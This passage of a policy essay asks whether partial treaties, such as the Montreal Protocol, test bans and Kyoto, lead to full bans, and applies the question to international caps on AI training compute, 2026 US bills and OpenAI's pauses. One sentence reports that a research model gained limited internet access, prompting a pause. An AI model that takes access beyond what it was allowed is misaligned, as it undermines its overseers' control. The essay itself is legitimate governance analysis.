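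A third of the treaty's parties could call a conference to strengthen it by amendment. In 1991 a group of countries without nuclear weapons used this clause to propose a complete ban on testing. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and two of them, the United States and Britain, opposed the ban.

Governments agreed on the text of a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and computer simulation had begun to offer a substitute for testing. The treaty has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Most governments have nevertheless stopped testing. Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that partial limits lead to a full stop, since a partial ban did come before the full one, but the full ban took another 33 years and depended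 on the end of the Cold War.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The parties agreed on deeper cuts for 2013 to 2020, but fewer countries took part, and the amendment setting those cuts came into force on the last day of that period.

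Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country sets its own target and should submit a stronger one every five years. But a country that misses its target faces no penalty, and the United States has left the agreement twice. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) calls the agreement's achievements meagre and notes that other climate negotiators have found the Montreal Protocol's design hard to copy.

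The table compares the features of each treaty when it began.

| | Montreal Protocol | Washington Naval Treaty | 1963 test ban | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | For developed countries |
| Scheduled review | At least every four years | Conference after eight years | No | Before each new period |
| Majority could tighten limits for all | Yes | No | No | No |
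| Trade bans on outsiders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harmless substitute | Within a few years | No | No | Partly, at high cost |
| Outsiders could check compliance | Mostly | Poorly | Well, except underground | Fairly well |
| What followed | Phaseout schedule within three years | More ship types limited, then collapse | Complete ban agreed after 33 years, not in force | Voluntary targets |

Comparing the Montreal Protocol with three other treaties cannot show which of its features mattered most, because it had several that the others lacked. Under those three treaties, governments moved the restricted activity to wherever the limit did not apply, such as cruisers, underground shafts or countries without emissions targets. Industry similarly replaced CFCs with HCFCs, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought HCFCs under control within five years of the original treaty.

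Downs and colleagues describe an oil pollution treaty that worked poorly until it changed what it limited. From 1954 to 1978, it restricted tankers' oil discharges at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit because nobody was watching most of the ocean. The parties then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had them and could detain any ship that didn't, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. AI negotiators might get a similar benefit from limiting hardware that inspectors can see, though the oil treaty took 24 years to make this change.

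### MIRI's stages and the case for starting small

MIRI's researchers think a limit has to be strict from the start because nobody can predict how much computing power a dangerous model needs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they also argue that a full stop must come before anyone trains such a model. Afterwards, governments would have to control the model's use as well as the training of new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. If the model could automate AI research, it might find algorithms that made hardware limits ineffective. Waiting also lets more chips spread around the world and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

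They nevertheless accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The hypothetical staged path in Appendix C of their draft therefore builds up to a halt through disclosure, without a weak limit first. In the first stage, the United States and China would also promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals or elections with AI, begin tracking chips and pay for research on verification. They would test their methods for checking chips while they negotiated the ban on large training runs in the third stage, so that the ban would not depend on untried methods. In the two stages after the treaty, governments would work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, and the world would then build superintelligence safely.

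This plan would produce records and trained inspectors without setting a ceiling that people might mistake for a safe level. But AI development would continue at full speed through the first three stages, and no company would gain from moving to the next stage.

MIRI's researchers themselves give the main argument for such steps, which is that arms control agreements have usually developed in stages and governments can act now even though they lack the will for a full agreement. Supporters of a weaker first rule go further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release on the planned SAFE AI Act, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" and says it is built to adapt as the technology changes. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity for similar reasons.

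Anthropic's recent call for a reporting threshold a tenth of California's is a small example of what these supporters hope for, since it was easier to propose once California's law existed. But a lower reporting threshold burdens a company far less than a lower limit on training.

### Partial measures in 2026

None of the main partial measures of 2026 caps training compute, and Congress has not passed any of the bills.

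| Measure | What it restricts | How it could tighten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Some or all training of its most capable models, for about two weeks at a time | No mechanism |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Release of dangerous models | States may pass stricter laws |
| MONITOR Act | Release without government approval | Regulator could demand more before approving |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Government could limit the growth of capabilities; states may go further |
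| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and its precursors | Starts with a ban |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | None announced |

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and resume, so neither pause obliges it to do more next time. But by the end of the second pause, it had a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A short pause can therefore produce tools that make the next one easier, which supports the second premise of the stepping-stone argument.

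Each of the three regulatory bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none would override stronger state laws, which they see as a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. As recently as July, when Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

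State laws can lead to tighter national ones, as they did with HFCs. After a federal court blocked the EPA's rules on these chemicals in 2017, 13 states passed their own. Manufacturers then faced requirements that varied by state, which gave Congress a reason to pass a national law in 2020. That law stopped states from adopting further rules for only five years, and by 2026 some were considering stricter ones. AI companies that sell one model nationwide might also ask for a national rule once states had passed their own. That took three years for HFCs, though, and a state cannot stop a company from training its model elsewhere.

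The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would let a regulator ask for stronger evidence of safety over time, but it applies to release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and keep it in-house. MIRI's researchers want a limit on training for this reason.

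Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar began by seeking a full stop. In early September, they announced their bill to ban superintelligence while much of Congress was away or busy with other matters, according to Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Supporters of a full stop sometimes ask for a partial limit first because it has a better chance of passing.

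Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In a November announcement, his office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. So far it includes no limits or dates. It resembles the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol, and it is less concrete than the Helsinki pledge of 1989, which named a year for ending CFCs.

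The compact may also be delaying a stronger measure in Britain, a domestic AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September. If the compact failed or took years to negotiate, Britain would have neither a compact nor a bill during that time.

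### Applying the premises to computing power

A weak limit on computing power would probably be easier to agree on than a strong one. Satellites could spot most serious violations of a high ceiling, so governments could do without most inspections. But such a treaty would create few inspectors, so it would do less to prepare governments for a stricter limit. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring a chip register and inspections from the start, even under a high ceiling, but then governments would have to accept the most intrusive part of a strong treaty immediately. Trump's rejection of any international scheme shows that even a weak limit would be hard to agree on in 2026.

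Companies that gain from further limits are harder to create for AI than they were for CFCs. American policy on HFCs shows how useful such companies can be. In 2025 and 2026 Congress stopped paying into the Multilateral Fund, and the EPA planned to delay its rules on HFCs. Yet by April 2026 the United States had not left the Kigali Amendment, and Congress had not tried to repeal its HFC law. Industry groups still supported the limits, partly because their members feared losing foreign markets. An AI treaty would need similar defenders, and the makers of chips with built-in safeguards are among the few obvious candidates. Inspectors, auditors and insurers would also gain from a limit, but they have much less money than the companies it would restrict.

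Companies would find it easier to accept cuts in the ceiling as better algorithms let them make the same product with less computing power. A company that needed 10²⁶ FLOP for a model in one year might need a third as much the next, and might then accept a ceiling a third as high. But a cut that only kept pace with better algorithms would not make AI any safer. A cut that held capabilities down would be about as hard to accept as at the start, or harder, because companies would be giving up a larger improvement every year.

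Enforcement would therefore have to grow stronger as the limit tightened, which is what the model of Downs and colleagues predicts. World trade is an encouraging precedent. Under the old GATT system, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When members agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they reversed the rule, so that a ruling and any retaliation took effect unless every member rejected them.

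MIRI's researchers list options that could do something similar for AI. The United States and China might install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters, or require chips to get approval from several countries to keep running. A treaty that began with a high ceiling could include these measures from the start, before either government had much reason to cheat. Each would have to trust that the other could not use them in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

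The last premise, about timing, is the weakest. Developed countries ended CFC production for domestic use nine years after the signing in Montreal. A compute treaty that began with a weak limit in 2027 and followed the same timetable would reach its strictest limit in 2036. MIRI's researchers cite independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If those forecasts are roughly right, the treaty would have to reach its strictest limit within one to six years, and it could do so only if its original text already contained the later cuts.
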